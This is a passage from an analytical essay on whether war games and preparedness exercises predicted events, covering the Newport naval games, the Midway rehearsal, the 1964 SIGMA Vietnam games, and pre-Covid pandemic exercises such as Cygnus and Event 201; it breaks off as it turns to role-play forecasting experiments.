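The games had limited influence even in the US Navy. After 1934, when the college became part of the navy's school system, the navy stopped asking it for advice on new warships. In 1939 and 1940, officers proposed a building programme that again favoured battleships over carriers.

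### What repetition added

Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, concludes that the games were not particularly innovative and attributes their effect largely to persistence, ubiquity and flexibility. That seems right, and arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a particular unusual but effective move has a 5% chance of coming up in any one game. In 127 independent games, the chance that it comes up at least once is 1 − 0.95¹²⁷, or more than 99.8%. The Newport games weren't fully independent, because successive classes were taught much the same things, but they still gave hundreds of officers a chance to try something different.

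As with RAND's collection of scenarios, the large number of games makes it less impressive that so little surprised Nimitz. Playing more games also can't produce a move that every player rules out, so if they all ruled out an attack on Pearl Harbor, it would not appear even in 127 games.

The navy learned so much from repeating its games because the problem stayed largely the same. Honolulu was always 4,767 nautical miles from Manila, with Japanese-held islands in between. Treaties limited the number of battleships on each side for much of the period, and officers could measure a ship's speed, fuel consumption and gun range. If the fleet arrived crippled year after year under different commanders, the cause was probably the plan rather than one player's mistakes. An exercise at sea might also reveal errors in the games' rules.

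A fixed opponent also let officers learn from playing the other side. The college's lectures were a poor guide to Japan. Vlahos describes one from 1915 that portrayed the Japanese as lacking initiative and originality, and speakers were still repeating its stereotypes in 1939. In the games, officers playing Japan had to find a way to wear down a stronger fleet, and they came up with night torpedo attacks. Friedman argues that Americans later attributed such tactics to Japanese national character when the real cause was Japan's situation. An officer who had played Japan was less likely to make that mistake than one who had only attended the lectures.

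### The Japanese game before Midway

Japan's navy also played war games, and one has become a standard warning about adjudication. In early May 1942, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki presided over a rehearsal of the coming attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The best-known account comes from a book by two former Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. Okumiya, who was an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that American bombers from Midway had scored nine hits on the Japanese carriers, sinking *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. Although *Kaga* was still ruled sunk, he later let it return for the next operation. A month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

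Historians generally accept that Ugaki overruled the umpire, but the details depend heavily on a single book, Fuchida's, published after Japan's defeat. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully have shown that Fuchida misdescribed important parts of the battle, so his account of the game may be unreliable too. The ruling was also more reasonable than it sounds. In the real battle, bombers based on Midway hit no carriers, so Ugaki's three hits were closer than the dice to what those bombers achieved. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the fatal damage.

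The way the Japanese framed the game was probably a bigger problem than the dice, because even an honest umpire can't do much for a game in which the enemy has to behave as the plan expects. Friedman describes it as a rehearsal in which the navy carried out its own plan and then asked whether anything could go wrong. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* likewise finds that Japanese games between the wars became deterministic. At Newport, players on both sides were normally free to wreck the other's plan, although Vlahos's list for the class of 1941 includes a game marked "one-sided".

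### How AI exercises compare

Intelligence Rising is the AI game most like the Newport games, because its teams oppose each other and its designers ran it many times under nearly the same rules. RAND also repeats its scenarios, but its players don't face an opposing team.

AI exercises have no equivalent of the gunnery tables, because nobody has a superintelligence to measure. The main competitors also change. The American company in Intelligence Rising was still Alphabet or Microsoft while OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming leaders in the real race. The Newport students belonged to the small profession that would later command the fleet, whereas few people who play a president or the head of an AI company will ever hold that job.

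Organisers of AI games could copy the navy's record-keeping much more easily. Van Auken could compare seven years of games because the college had kept their histories. Intelligence Rising has forms for only 17 of its 43 sessions. Hanley proposes pooling the moves and outcomes of games that different organisations play about the same crisis. In 2017, when he wrote, secrecy and commercial restrictions prevented the US military and intelligence agencies from doing this.

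## The 1964 Vietnam games and the dispute over crisis games

The 1933 game at Newport helped change the American war plan because the navy's senior officer read the analysis and acted on it. In 1964 the Pentagon played two games about Vietnam, SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64, in which the United States bombed North Vietnam and got no closer to winning. In 1965 the United States bombed North Vietnam anyway, with much the same result. The games have been credited with predicting the war at least since the Los Angeles Times published *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), but they deserve only part of that credit.

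In early 1964 the South Vietnamese government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. The United States had military advisers in the South but no ground combat units. Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, argued that bombing the North would save the South, because the government in Hanoi would call off the war rather than lose the industry it had built. Both games tested this idea.

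### April: two moves and a dead end

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA I-64 from 6 to 9 April 1964. Its *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game of two moves and three teams of about 15 players each. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and the third China. The umpires relied on judgement rather than fixed rules. Most of the players were lieutenant colonels, colonels, brigadier generals and civilians of similar rank, and more senior officials reviewed their conclusions.

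The game opened on an imagined 15 June 1964, when the capture of an American airman exposed how deeply the United States was already involved. On 6 June, communist forces in Laos shot down and captured a real US Navy pilot. The designers had already written such a capture into the game, and a State Department official who reviewed the game had considered it highly probable.

The American team increased the pressure on the North, and the North's players responded by sending more troops into the South, where an already bad situation got worse. By the end, the Americans had to choose between greatly expanding the war, at the risk of bringing in China as in Korea, and backing down and losing credibility.

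Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, later wrote the agency's history of the period, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. In it he recalls that the game upset him and a colleague so much that they sent a critique to John McCone, the agency's director. They argued that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South itself, so even ending Northern support completely would not guarantee victory.

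### September: the officials play

SIGMA II-64 took place from 8 to 17 September, a few weeks after clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to authorise the use of force. This time many of the players would also advise President Johnson on the real war. They included McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force; and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. Each side had a senior team to set policy and a second team to turn it into moves.

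Play began on an imagined 12 April 1965. The American team ordered a partial mobilisation, sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, and put three more divisions into Thailand. The communist side avoided a direct fight. It worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government, shelled airfields the Americans were using, and publicised the horrors of the bombing. The Americans called up six more divisions, mined Haiphong harbour, and bombed bridges, airfields and factories. The umpires ruled that the Americans had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's list, but troops kept moving south.

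A real coup attempt in Saigon interrupted Bundy during the second session. By the last session the Americans were planning landings in North Vietnam, facing a Chinese division in northern Laos and bombing targets in China. They disagreed about whether to use nuclear weapons there. The umpires had earlier refused to let the Americans use nuclear weapons or let Chinese troops enter the fighting.

### The match with the war

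| | In the games | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Marines | The president sends a force on 26 February 1965 and orders a base at Danang | Johnson approves a force for Danang on the same day, and it lands on 8 March |
| Hanoi's response | More troops go south | More troops go south |
| Effect of the bombing | It does not stop the insurgency | It does not stop the insurgency |
| Mobilisation | Partial mobilisation at once, then six more divisions | A gradual build-up, mostly without the reserves |
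| Haiphong harbour | The Americans mine it early in the campaign | The Americans mine it in 1972 |
| China | The Americans bomb China and confront its troops in Laos | China sends support troops to the North but does not fight a ground war against the Americans |

The games were most accurate on the main question. Sustained bombing began in March 1965 and continued, with pauses, until late 1968, while Hanoi sent more and more regular troops south. The first Marine brigade had nearly 5,000 men, and more than 38,000 Marines were in the country by the end of 1965, according to *U.S. Marines in Vietnam* (Johnson, 1978). Total American strength rose from about 70,000 in June 1965 to nearly 500,000 by the end of 1967. A Pentagon memorandum from May 1967, published in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*, said there appeared to be "no attractive course of action". It said more force was unlikely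 to change Hanoi's mind and the existing policy would not satisfy the American public. The players had reached a similar dead end in April 1964.

The games did worse on escalation. Within weeks of game time, SIGMA II-64 moved to steps that the real government took years later or never took. Fear of China was common among officials regardless of the game. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* warned in early 1965 that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China in six to nine months. The game was wrong about what Johnson would do, but it may still have been a fair warning about a faster escalation, because he kept the bombing limited partly to avoid such a war.

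### What later writers added

The best-known match is the date of the Marine deployment, which the game's designers set. The game dates the deployment to 26 February, but play began on 12 April of the game's calendar, so the deployment was part of the background that players received at the start. Ford instead attributes the decision to the officer who played the president. He compares the game's date with the actual landing ten days later, but *Records of the USMC in the Vietnam War* gives a closer match, because it dates Johnson's approval of the force to 26 February.

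The designers still deserve credit for expecting Marines to be sent at all. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, part of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, records that in 1964 the government made contingency plans for more pressure on the North but no similar plans for ground troops in the South. But the designers got the exact day right by luck. An informed designer who in September 1964 expected Marines in the first half of 1965, and picked a day at random, would have had a 1 in 181 chance of choosing the right one.

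The claim about troop numbers is weaker. In an article that *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes at length, H.R. McMaster, a historian and later a national security adviser, wrote that the game ended with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam after five years of fighting. Neither game seems to have covered close to five years. Officials who dismissed SIGMA I-64 complained at the time that it covered only 60 days. SIGMA II-64's scenario opened in April 1965, and one of its later events, the ambush of an American battalion in Laos, was dated 24 May. Somebody may well have estimated McMaster's figures in discussion, but the players can hardly have played out a war of that length.

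The Hoover Institution (2024) also credits the games with predicting massive discontent at home. The report on SIGMA I-64 did say that the strategy would need strong backing from Congress and the public. But Ford and his colleague complained that the game seriously underestimated opposition from both. In 1966, the umpires of a later SIGMA game still thought the American team was giving public opinion too little weight.

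### Others had already predicted it

An informed person in 1964 could have doubted the bombing without a game. On 1 March, five weeks before SIGMA I-64, an interagency group of 12 officials finished a study of Rostow's plan. They concluded that bombing would probably not make Hanoi call off the war and that failure would do more damage once the United States was more deeply committed. The CIA's estimates office had held much the same view since at least 1961.

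On 9 October, after both games, the intelligence agencies issued a more optimistic joint estimate that gradual bombing would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly judging that Hanoi was more likely to step them up. The games were a better guide than the joint estimate but no better than the March study.

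Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found the same warning in games from 1962 to 1967, despite changes in scenarios, rules and players. Players in 1962 already thought that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time". As at Newport, the repetition makes it less likely that one eccentric team produced the result, but the umpires, who had to decide how much bombing the North could withstand, may all have started from the same assumption. In 1964 the director of one game thought the North could probably absorb anything South Vietnam could then inflict by air or commando raid. He may have been right, but that conclusion did not come from the players.

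### Why the bombing went ahead

At the end of May 1964, George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a list of six questions with his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to the Secretary of State*. In the fifth, Ball asked why the government was considering air attacks when a recent war game had shown that they didn't work. He had already asked colleagues, who told him that the game was crudely played and too short. Those answers did not satisfy him, because even a crude game had revealed serious disadvantages that nobody had taken into account in the plans.

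Other officials also objected to the games. Bundy found the result "too harsh", LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara, the defense secretary, thought they overrated human emotion and underrated rational calculation of damage. LeMay's complaint fits SIGMA II-64 poorly, because the umpires let the bombers destroy every target on the list and doubted only that this would end the insurgency. LeMay favoured a sharp, overwhelming campaign of 16 days, so he could treat the failure of bombing as an argument for a heavier campaign.

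Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, so he may not have known about them. Sceptical intelligence also had difficulty reaching him. After the November 1964 election, a working group under William Bundy, McGeorge's brother, considered how to expand the war rather than whether to. Its intelligence panel doubted that bombing would work, but when Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention those doubts.

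Perhaps the biggest obstacle was that the games offered no better alternative to bombing. Ball's first question to Rusk was whether officials expected the bombing to work or simply couldn't think of anything else. Ford, in *The US Decision To Go Big*, thinks they were convinced that their plans were the only hope of preventing a collapse of morale in South Vietnam. The historian Mark Moyar similarly said at the Hoover Institution that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought losing South Vietnam would be far worse. Someone who believed that could accept everything the players had found and still bomb. To change his mind, the games would have had to compare bombing with withdrawal or a negotiated settlement, and the players in April had themselves concluded that backing down would be damaging.

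### Accurate games and useful games

A game is accurate if later events or decisions match it, and it is used if somebody decides differently because of it. The SIGMA games were fairly accurate about bombing but had almost no effect on policy. The navy dropped its plan because of the 1933 Newport game, so nobody can check that game's warning. War games are hard to judge by their record because the warnings that people can check are mostly those that nobody acted on. The games known to be accurate will therefore tend to be ones that were ignored.

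Officials also don't have to believe a game's result to make use of it. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* accepts that policymakers were right to doubt the games as predictions but faults them for not re-examining the assumptions behind the strategy. Ball did question those assumptions, using the game to ask for reasons without claiming that it had proved anything about the war. The game was only one of his arguments, but he told Rusk that he and a colleague had considerably slowed the planning by such questioning. In October he sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long critique of the whole policy, this time citing the March study.

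A game can also match later events because its players go on to make the real decisions. The American team's opening moves in SIGMA II-64 closely followed existing contingency plans, and several of its members later helped decide on the real bombing, so it is not very surprising that their real choices resembled those in the game. For an AI exercise, this suggests that recruiting people who will actually hold the relevant jobs could improve forecasts of their decisions without making those decisions better.

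### Levine, Schelling and Jones

While the Pentagon was playing these games, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones were arguing at RAND about whether such games were any good. They circulated their drafts through RAND's internal mail in 1964. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

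Levine argued that crisis games mislead because people mistake a vivid game for evidence. A man who plays Ho Chi Minh for several days, with colleagues reacting to his every decision, feels he has gained experience, but he has only seen a few Americans respond to a story that other Americans wrote. A different team might have produced a different ending.

The SIGMA record supports Levine's argument that a game is not evidence better than it supports his fear that vivid play makes people credulous. If he had been right about credulity, the officials who played in September should have lost faith in the bombing. Instead, several of them found fault with the game. Ford was impressed by SIGMA I-64, but his critique rested on what the CIA already knew about the Viet Cong. The mistake Levine feared is easier to find among later writers who treat a matching date as proof of foresight. His argument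 about evidence still holds, because an official who relied on SIGMA II-64 would have been right about the bombing and wrong about China, and could not have learned from the play which result to trust.

Schelling defended the games because people can learn from facing an opponent who thinks independently. An analyst working alone can write moves for both sides, but he always knows what his own threats mean, and he can't list the things that would never occur to him. In a game, the other team may misread a threat, or understand it and ignore it.

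That was a serious weakness in Rostow's plan, which treated bombs partly as messages. In both games the team playing North Vietnam received the message and kept fighting. Yet in November 1964 Rostow was still describing the bombing as a signal that the United States would meet any escalation. In February 1965, five months after playing in SIGMA II-64, McGeorge Bundy telephoned from Saigon to recommend immediate retaliation for a Viet Cong attack on an American base. Players could have learned the lesson Schelling hoped for, but playing the game was not enough to teach it to someone already committed to a policy. Because the lesson came from Americans playing the Vietnamese, it also needed support from people who knew Hanoi well, some of which the March study had already supplied.

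Jones was one of the main people behind RAND's own series of crisis games. The report on that series, Averch and Lavin's (1964) *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, makes a more modest case for the method than Schelling does. It treats games as a fairly cheap way to find the political and military limits on decisions, and to help military planners anticipate what leaders will need in a crisis. It also compares escalation in games with escalation in real crises, without assuming that the two are alike.

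By this practical standard, SIGMA II-64 did rather well. Its players found that sending the troops they wanted would require declaring a national emergency, and that a president would need another incident as prominent as the Tonkin Gulf clashes to justify doing so. Johnson avoided declaring one by building up slowly and relying on the draft, so the prediction failed. But the players had identified a real constraint, and in September 1964, six months before the Marines landed, planners could have used it to work out what a large ground war would require.

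## Pandemic exercises before Covid-19

Officials can fail to act on an accurate exercise even when they agree with its findings. The officials who brushed aside the SIGMA games in 1964 had a policy to defend, but British and American health officials mostly agreed with the findings of their own pandemic exercises, and both countries were still badly unprepared when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

Four exercises from the years before Covid-19 are useful to compare because two featured a coronavirus and two featured influenza, the disease both governments mainly expected.

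| | Alice | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion | Event 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 February 2016 | 18–20 October 2016 | 13–16 August 2019 | 18 October 2019 |
| Organiser | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | Public Health England, for the Department of Health | US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, World Economic Forum, Gates Foundation |
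| Disease | MERS, a coronavirus, from Saudi Arabia | A new influenza | H7N9 bird flu from China | A new coronavirus from pig farms in Brazil |
| Assumed size | 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts | Up to half the UK affected; 200,000–400,000 or about 450,000 deaths | 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital, 586,000 dead | 65 million dead worldwide in 18 months |
| Players | 32 people, mostly health officials | More than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and others | 15 leaders from business, government and public health |

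Both figures for deaths in Cygnus come from the same report. The higher one follows from the designers' assumptions. If half of 60 million people fall ill and 1.5% of those who fall ill die, there are 450,000 deaths.

### What the players ran into

Davies (2016), then England's chief medical officer, commissioned Exercise Alice after an outbreak of MERS in South Korea. Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day tabletop exercise whose scenario began with 60 travellers returning from Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them went to different hospitals with flu-like symptoms.

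The players argued most about restricting the movements of patients and their contacts. Some thought enforced quarantine impractical and legally doubtful. Others raised the possibility of holding people in hotels, as South Korea had done. They didn't settle the question, but asked for a plan comparing the options. Their 12 actions also included a plan for testing people outside hospital, a live database of contacts, a briefing on South Korea's response and a video on how to use personal protective equipment (PPE).

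Cygnus was much larger, and most participants worked from their usual offices. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. They considered reserving scarce hospital treatment for the patients most likely to benefit, and moving other patients into social care to free beds. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Its 22 lessons included the need to write a single overall plan, prepare emergency legislation, study how the public would react, and find extra capacity in social care and for handling the dead.

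The Crimson Contagion exercise began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the federal response but had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay them. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and the report predicted that other countries would keep their own stocks. The report recommended more domestic manufacturing, clearer rules for using the Defense Production Act, and a single process for states to request supplies.

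Event 201 lasted three and a half hours and was livestreamed as well as shown to an invited audience. Players watched fictional news broadcasts and discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication. *Event 201*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the seven recommendations the organisers made afterwards. The organisers wanted larger international stockpiles, more capacity to make vaccines and tests, agreements with companies about logistics, and better ways to counter misinformation. They also wanted countries to keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic.

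### Compared with 2020

| | In the exercises | In the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Coronaviruses in Alice and Event 201, influenza in the other two | A coronavirus |
| Spread without symptoms | People with mild symptoms spread the virus in Event 201; Alice's players discuss contacts who have no symptoms | People with no symptoms spread the virus |
| Lockdowns | No UK exercise rehearses one; Crimson Contagion includes social distancing and remote work | The UK orders people to stay at home on 23 March 2020 |
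| Testing | Alice's players ask for a plan to test outside hospitals, in a small outbreak | The UK has to build mass testing from scratch |
| Protective equipment | Alice's players suggest using pandemic stockpiles; Crimson Contagion's players foresee a global shortage | Buyers compete worldwide, and some British workplaces run short |
| Schools | Cygnus produces a call to study closures; closures are uneven in Crimson Contagion | Most British and American schools close in March 2020, and reopening is uneven |
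| Vaccine | None in the first year of Event 201 | The UK starts vaccinating on 8 December 2020 |
| Levels of government | States and HHS disagree over supplies; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland feel left out of decisions in Cygnus | States and Washington disagree over supplies; the four UK nations adopt different rules |

Choosing the right virus family helped less than one might expect. Exercise Alice had a coronavirus but only 50 cases, so players could still consider tracing each patient's contacts. In Event 201, the designers based the disease largely on SARS, the coronavirus behind the 2003 outbreak, but let people with mild symptoms spread it in the community. Including mild spreaders was probably the best design choice in any of the four exercises, because a disease is much harder to contain when many carriers don't know they are ill.

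Alice's players nearly identified the same problem. Public Health England counted someone as a close contact only after more than 15 minutes face to face with a confirmed patient with symptoms. The players asked whether this was the right definition and what to do about high-risk contacts who seemed well. In 2020, contact tracers who followed this definition strictly would have missed everyone who caught the virus from a person without symptoms.

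The influenza exercises did better at anticipating the scale of the disaster. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports more than 235,000 UK deaths involving Covid by the end of 2023, which is within the lower range for Cygnus. The comparison is rough, because lockdowns and vaccines prevented many deaths and the actual deaths were spread over almost four years. Still, anyone who took Cygnus seriously would have expected a pandemic to be a major problem.

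Event 201 was too pessimistic about how soon vaccines would be available. Britain began vaccinating less than a year after doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases. An error like this can affect other decisions, because a government has more reason to impose a lockdown if it expects a vaccine within months.

Some of the best matches with the real pandemic involve the players' behaviour. During Crimson Contagion, a state asked for its full allocation of ventilators from the national stockpile, and HHS refused because it had assessed the state's needs differently. In March 2020 New York's governor asked for 30,000 ventilators, and President Trump publicly doubted that the state needed so many. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also sent the White House separate briefings during the exercise, which left officials unsure whose to use. In the real pandemic, FEMA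 took over the lead from HHS in March. The players' behaviour anticipated actual disputes fairly closely, but states and Washington often argue about disaster aid, so disputes of this kind were likely anyway.

The similar result in Cygnus is weaker evidence, because the players were partly reacting to gaps in the exercise. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland complained that they had no proper say in decisions such as releasing a stockpile of the antiviral drug Relenza. But the organisers had left out the usual meetings of the four health ministers for logistical reasons, and had not invited the three governments to some preparatory meetings.

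Crimson Contagion gave American officials an unexpectedly detailed warning about school closures. In the exercise, federal health officials advised states to delay reopening schools for six weeks, but local districts often had the final say and made different decisions. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and state officials realised that some children got their only hot meals at school. Several states found closures much more complicated than they had assumed. On schools, Public Health England's report on Cygnus recommended only that the education department study the effects of closures and consider using retired teachers to keep schools open.

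Event 201's advice on travel is harder to grade. Its organisers warned that fear could lead governments to close borders and businesses without good reason, and recommended resisting that pressure. They anticipated the pressure correctly, and most governments did close them in 2020. But the case for the closures was stronger than the recommendations implied, since border controls can slow a disease before it becomes established.

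### The wrong pandemic, and two other failures

The UK has examined its exercises more thoroughly than most countries, through a public inquiry led by Baroness Hallett, a former judge. The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, July 2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It also found that officials had failed to finish work they knew was necessary and had never rehearsed some of the most important responses. A better choice of scenario would have corrected only the first of these failures.

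The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, planned for the wrong scenario, an influenza pandemic, and ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Cygnus also focused on influenza. Because the exercise started in week seven of the simulated pandemic, players practised coping with mass illness and death but could not try to stop the virus early. In a statement in Parallel Parliament (2020), a minister acknowledged that Cygnus was not designed to consider other diseases or ways to prevent widespread transmission.

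Cygnus still led to some useful preparation, although its scenario was inaccurate. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill after the exercise, and in 2020 the government adapted it into emergency legislation for Covid-19. The difference in disease hardly mattered for the bill because ministers needed extra powers in either kind of pandemic.

Quarantine is the clearest case of a problem that officials found and didn't fix. Players in Exercise Alice asked for a quarantine plan in February 2016. That September, the Department of Health's board acknowledged that isolating thousands of people would cause "significant issues". But the department had put its study of quarantine in East Asia on hold while it reordered its priorities. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's senior civil servant, accepted that by 2020 there had been no debate about isolating large numbers of people in a pandemic.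 The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to oversee much of the preparation, did not meet for at least a year, until 23 January 2020.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* states that the government accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations from Cygnus, but Hallett found that many recommendations from exercises remained unfinished or forgotten. Both accounts can be true, because a department can act on a recommendation without completing it.

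Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for completing Alice's 12 actions either. When someone asked for the status of each under freedom of information law, UKHSA (2023), the agency that replaced Public Health England, replied that several had been outside its predecessor's remit. It pointed to MERS guidance that Public Health England had published. That guidance would help a doctor with a suspected case, but it could not replace a plan to quarantine thousands of people.

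Secrecy made it harder for others to act on the exercises' findings. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency planning in their areas, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not get the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body had gone to court. It learned of Alice only in autumn 2022, although Leigh Day's *Coronavirus simulation report Exercise Alice among seven released after campaign* (2021) had announced the release of the Alice report a year earlier, after a campaign by Moosa Qureshi, a National Health Service doctor. The association's chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the quarantine problem would have changed local planning, which may be true, though he said it with hindsight.

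HHS had much less time to act on its exercise than the British government. Its letter introducing the report on Crimson Contagion is dated 9 December 2019, and the report came out in January 2020. A draft existed by October, according to *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a New York Times article reposted by Pulse Uganda. In a few months, officials could have clarified who was in charge, but they could hardly have built an industry for masks and syringes. It would therefore be unfair to treat every American shortage in 2020 as proof that HHS had ignored its exercise.

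Nobody had considered some of the responses that turned out to be most important. Hallett found that no exercise in any part of the UK had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Public Health England had never planned to test on what would now be called a large scale. Its former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the inquiry that with the most dangerous infectious diseases, "large scale" had meant a few hundred people.

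British officials had most of what they needed to think of these responses. Exercise Alice involved a new kind of threat and raised questions about quarantine, while Exercise Cygnus involved an enormous number of cases. The same agency ran both within nine months, but Hallett found that nobody at the agency or the department had compared them and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. If someone had imagined Alice's virus spreading as widely as the influenza in Cygnus, players would soon have run out of hospital beds for isolating patients and staff for tracing contacts. They would then have had to discuss testing on a much larger scale and keeping healthy people at home.

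Hallett's remedies fit these causes reasonably well. She recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years. Outside experts would challenge the planners with "what if" questions, and ministers would check that departments acted on the results. She accepted that exercises are expensive and can distract officials from urgent work, but thought the benefits were greater. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that she commented in January 2025 on the governments' responses to her report. The UK government held a large national exercise, Pegasus, that autumn.

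The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic, and its verdict was "too little, too late", according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the inquiry's advice that governments plan for many scenarios, while accepting that no plan can cover everything. That advice should help when planners have prepared for the wrong scenario, but it will help less when officials have a good plan and hesitate to use it.

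### Did Event 201 show foreknowledge?

Event 201 took place about ten weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the pneumonia cases that turned out to be Covid-19. Its scenario was a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, and George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, was one of the players. Some people concluded that the organisers knew what was coming. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that the exercise had not been a prediction and that the inputs to its model did not resemble the real virus.

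The details support that reply. The fictional disease began on Brazilian pig farms and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The World Health Organization had counted just over seven million deaths from Covid-19 by March 2024. The true number is probably much higher, but those deaths occurred over a far longer period. Early in the pandemic, Nautilus' *The good and bad news of a coronavirus pandemic model* called 65 million "likely far too high". The organisers were also wrong about the vaccine. They had an obvious reason to choose a coronavirus, since SARS and MERS had both caused alarming outbreaks in the previous two decades. Inviting China's leading public health official to an exercise about a global pandemic was not suspicious either.

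The timing, though still striking, needs no special explanation. If people somewhere hold a coronavirus exercise about once a year, at random times, the chance that at least one takes place in the ten weeks before a pandemic begins is 1 − e^(−10/52), or about 17%. The yearly rate is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Scotland also held a MERS exercise in 2016, which makes three with Alice and Event 201 in under four years.

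Even this calculation makes the coincidence look rarer than it was, because it counts only coronaviruses. People can pick out the matching exercise afterwards, just as they could pick Viral Uplift from RAND's collection of scenarios if AI ever produced a pandemic virus. If the pandemic had been influenza, they would have pointed to Crimson Contagion, in which the virus came from China and reached the United States in 2019. The Johns Hopkins center's previous exercise, Clade X in 2018, featured a genetically altered virus (Avian Flu Diary, 2019), and no such pandemic followed.

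A plausible scenario will sometimes resemble what happens next because its designers study the same dangers that cause real disasters. Event 201's resemblance to Covid-19 suggests that its designers understood the risk, and they deserve some credit for including spread by people with mild symptoms. To show foreknowledge, the exercise would have had to match details that the designers could not have taken from earlier outbreaks, such as the city where the disease appeared or its death rate, and it got those wrong.

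### What a comparison would need

Judging how well pandemic exercises predict outbreaks would require listing all the exercises held over a long period, including forgotten ones, and counting how many resembled a later outbreak. People discuss the four exercises here largely because of what happened in 2020, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Judging whether exercises help requires comparing similar places that did and did not hold them. The UK and the US held elaborate exercises and suffered badly from Covid-19, but both might have done worse without them. South Korea did much better early on, and Wormald attributed the difference to its much greater capacity to contain an outbreak. It had built that capacity after a real MERS outbreak in 2015, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. Its success is evidence that countries can learn from experience, but it is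 little evidence on whether exercises can substitute for experience.

Players' opinions are not much help in judging an exercise. Of the 32 participants in Exercise Alice, 21 returned feedback forms, and all 21 agreed that it had achieved its aim and highlighted important areas for improvement. They had good reason to think so on the day, but they could not know that the quarantine plan they had asked for would still be missing four years later.

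A better comparison would be between the 2020 responses of the eight local forums that took part in Cygnus and those of the other 34, or between the 12 American states in Crimson Contagion and the other 38. Raw death rates would mislead, because New York took part in Crimson Contagion and was also among the first places with a large outbreak. The places that joined may also have been better prepared already. Six of the eight British forums had exercised their influenza plans since 2014. A fair test would match places by the timing of their first outbreak and their earlier preparation, then compare something the exercise could plausibly have changed, such as how quickly they distributed protective equipment.

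## Experiments on whether role-play predicts decisions

Researchers can give the same small conflict to many groups of people and count how many reach the decision that the real parties reached, whereas they cannot rerun a pandemic with and without an exercise. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran the main experiments of this kind. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, an electricity company, played the managers of competing generators before the government reorganised the market in 1999. Their behaviour in the game differed so much from what they expected in the real market that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the game had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". One such match could be luck, so Green set out to measure how often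 role-play predicts a decision correctly.

### How the experiments worked

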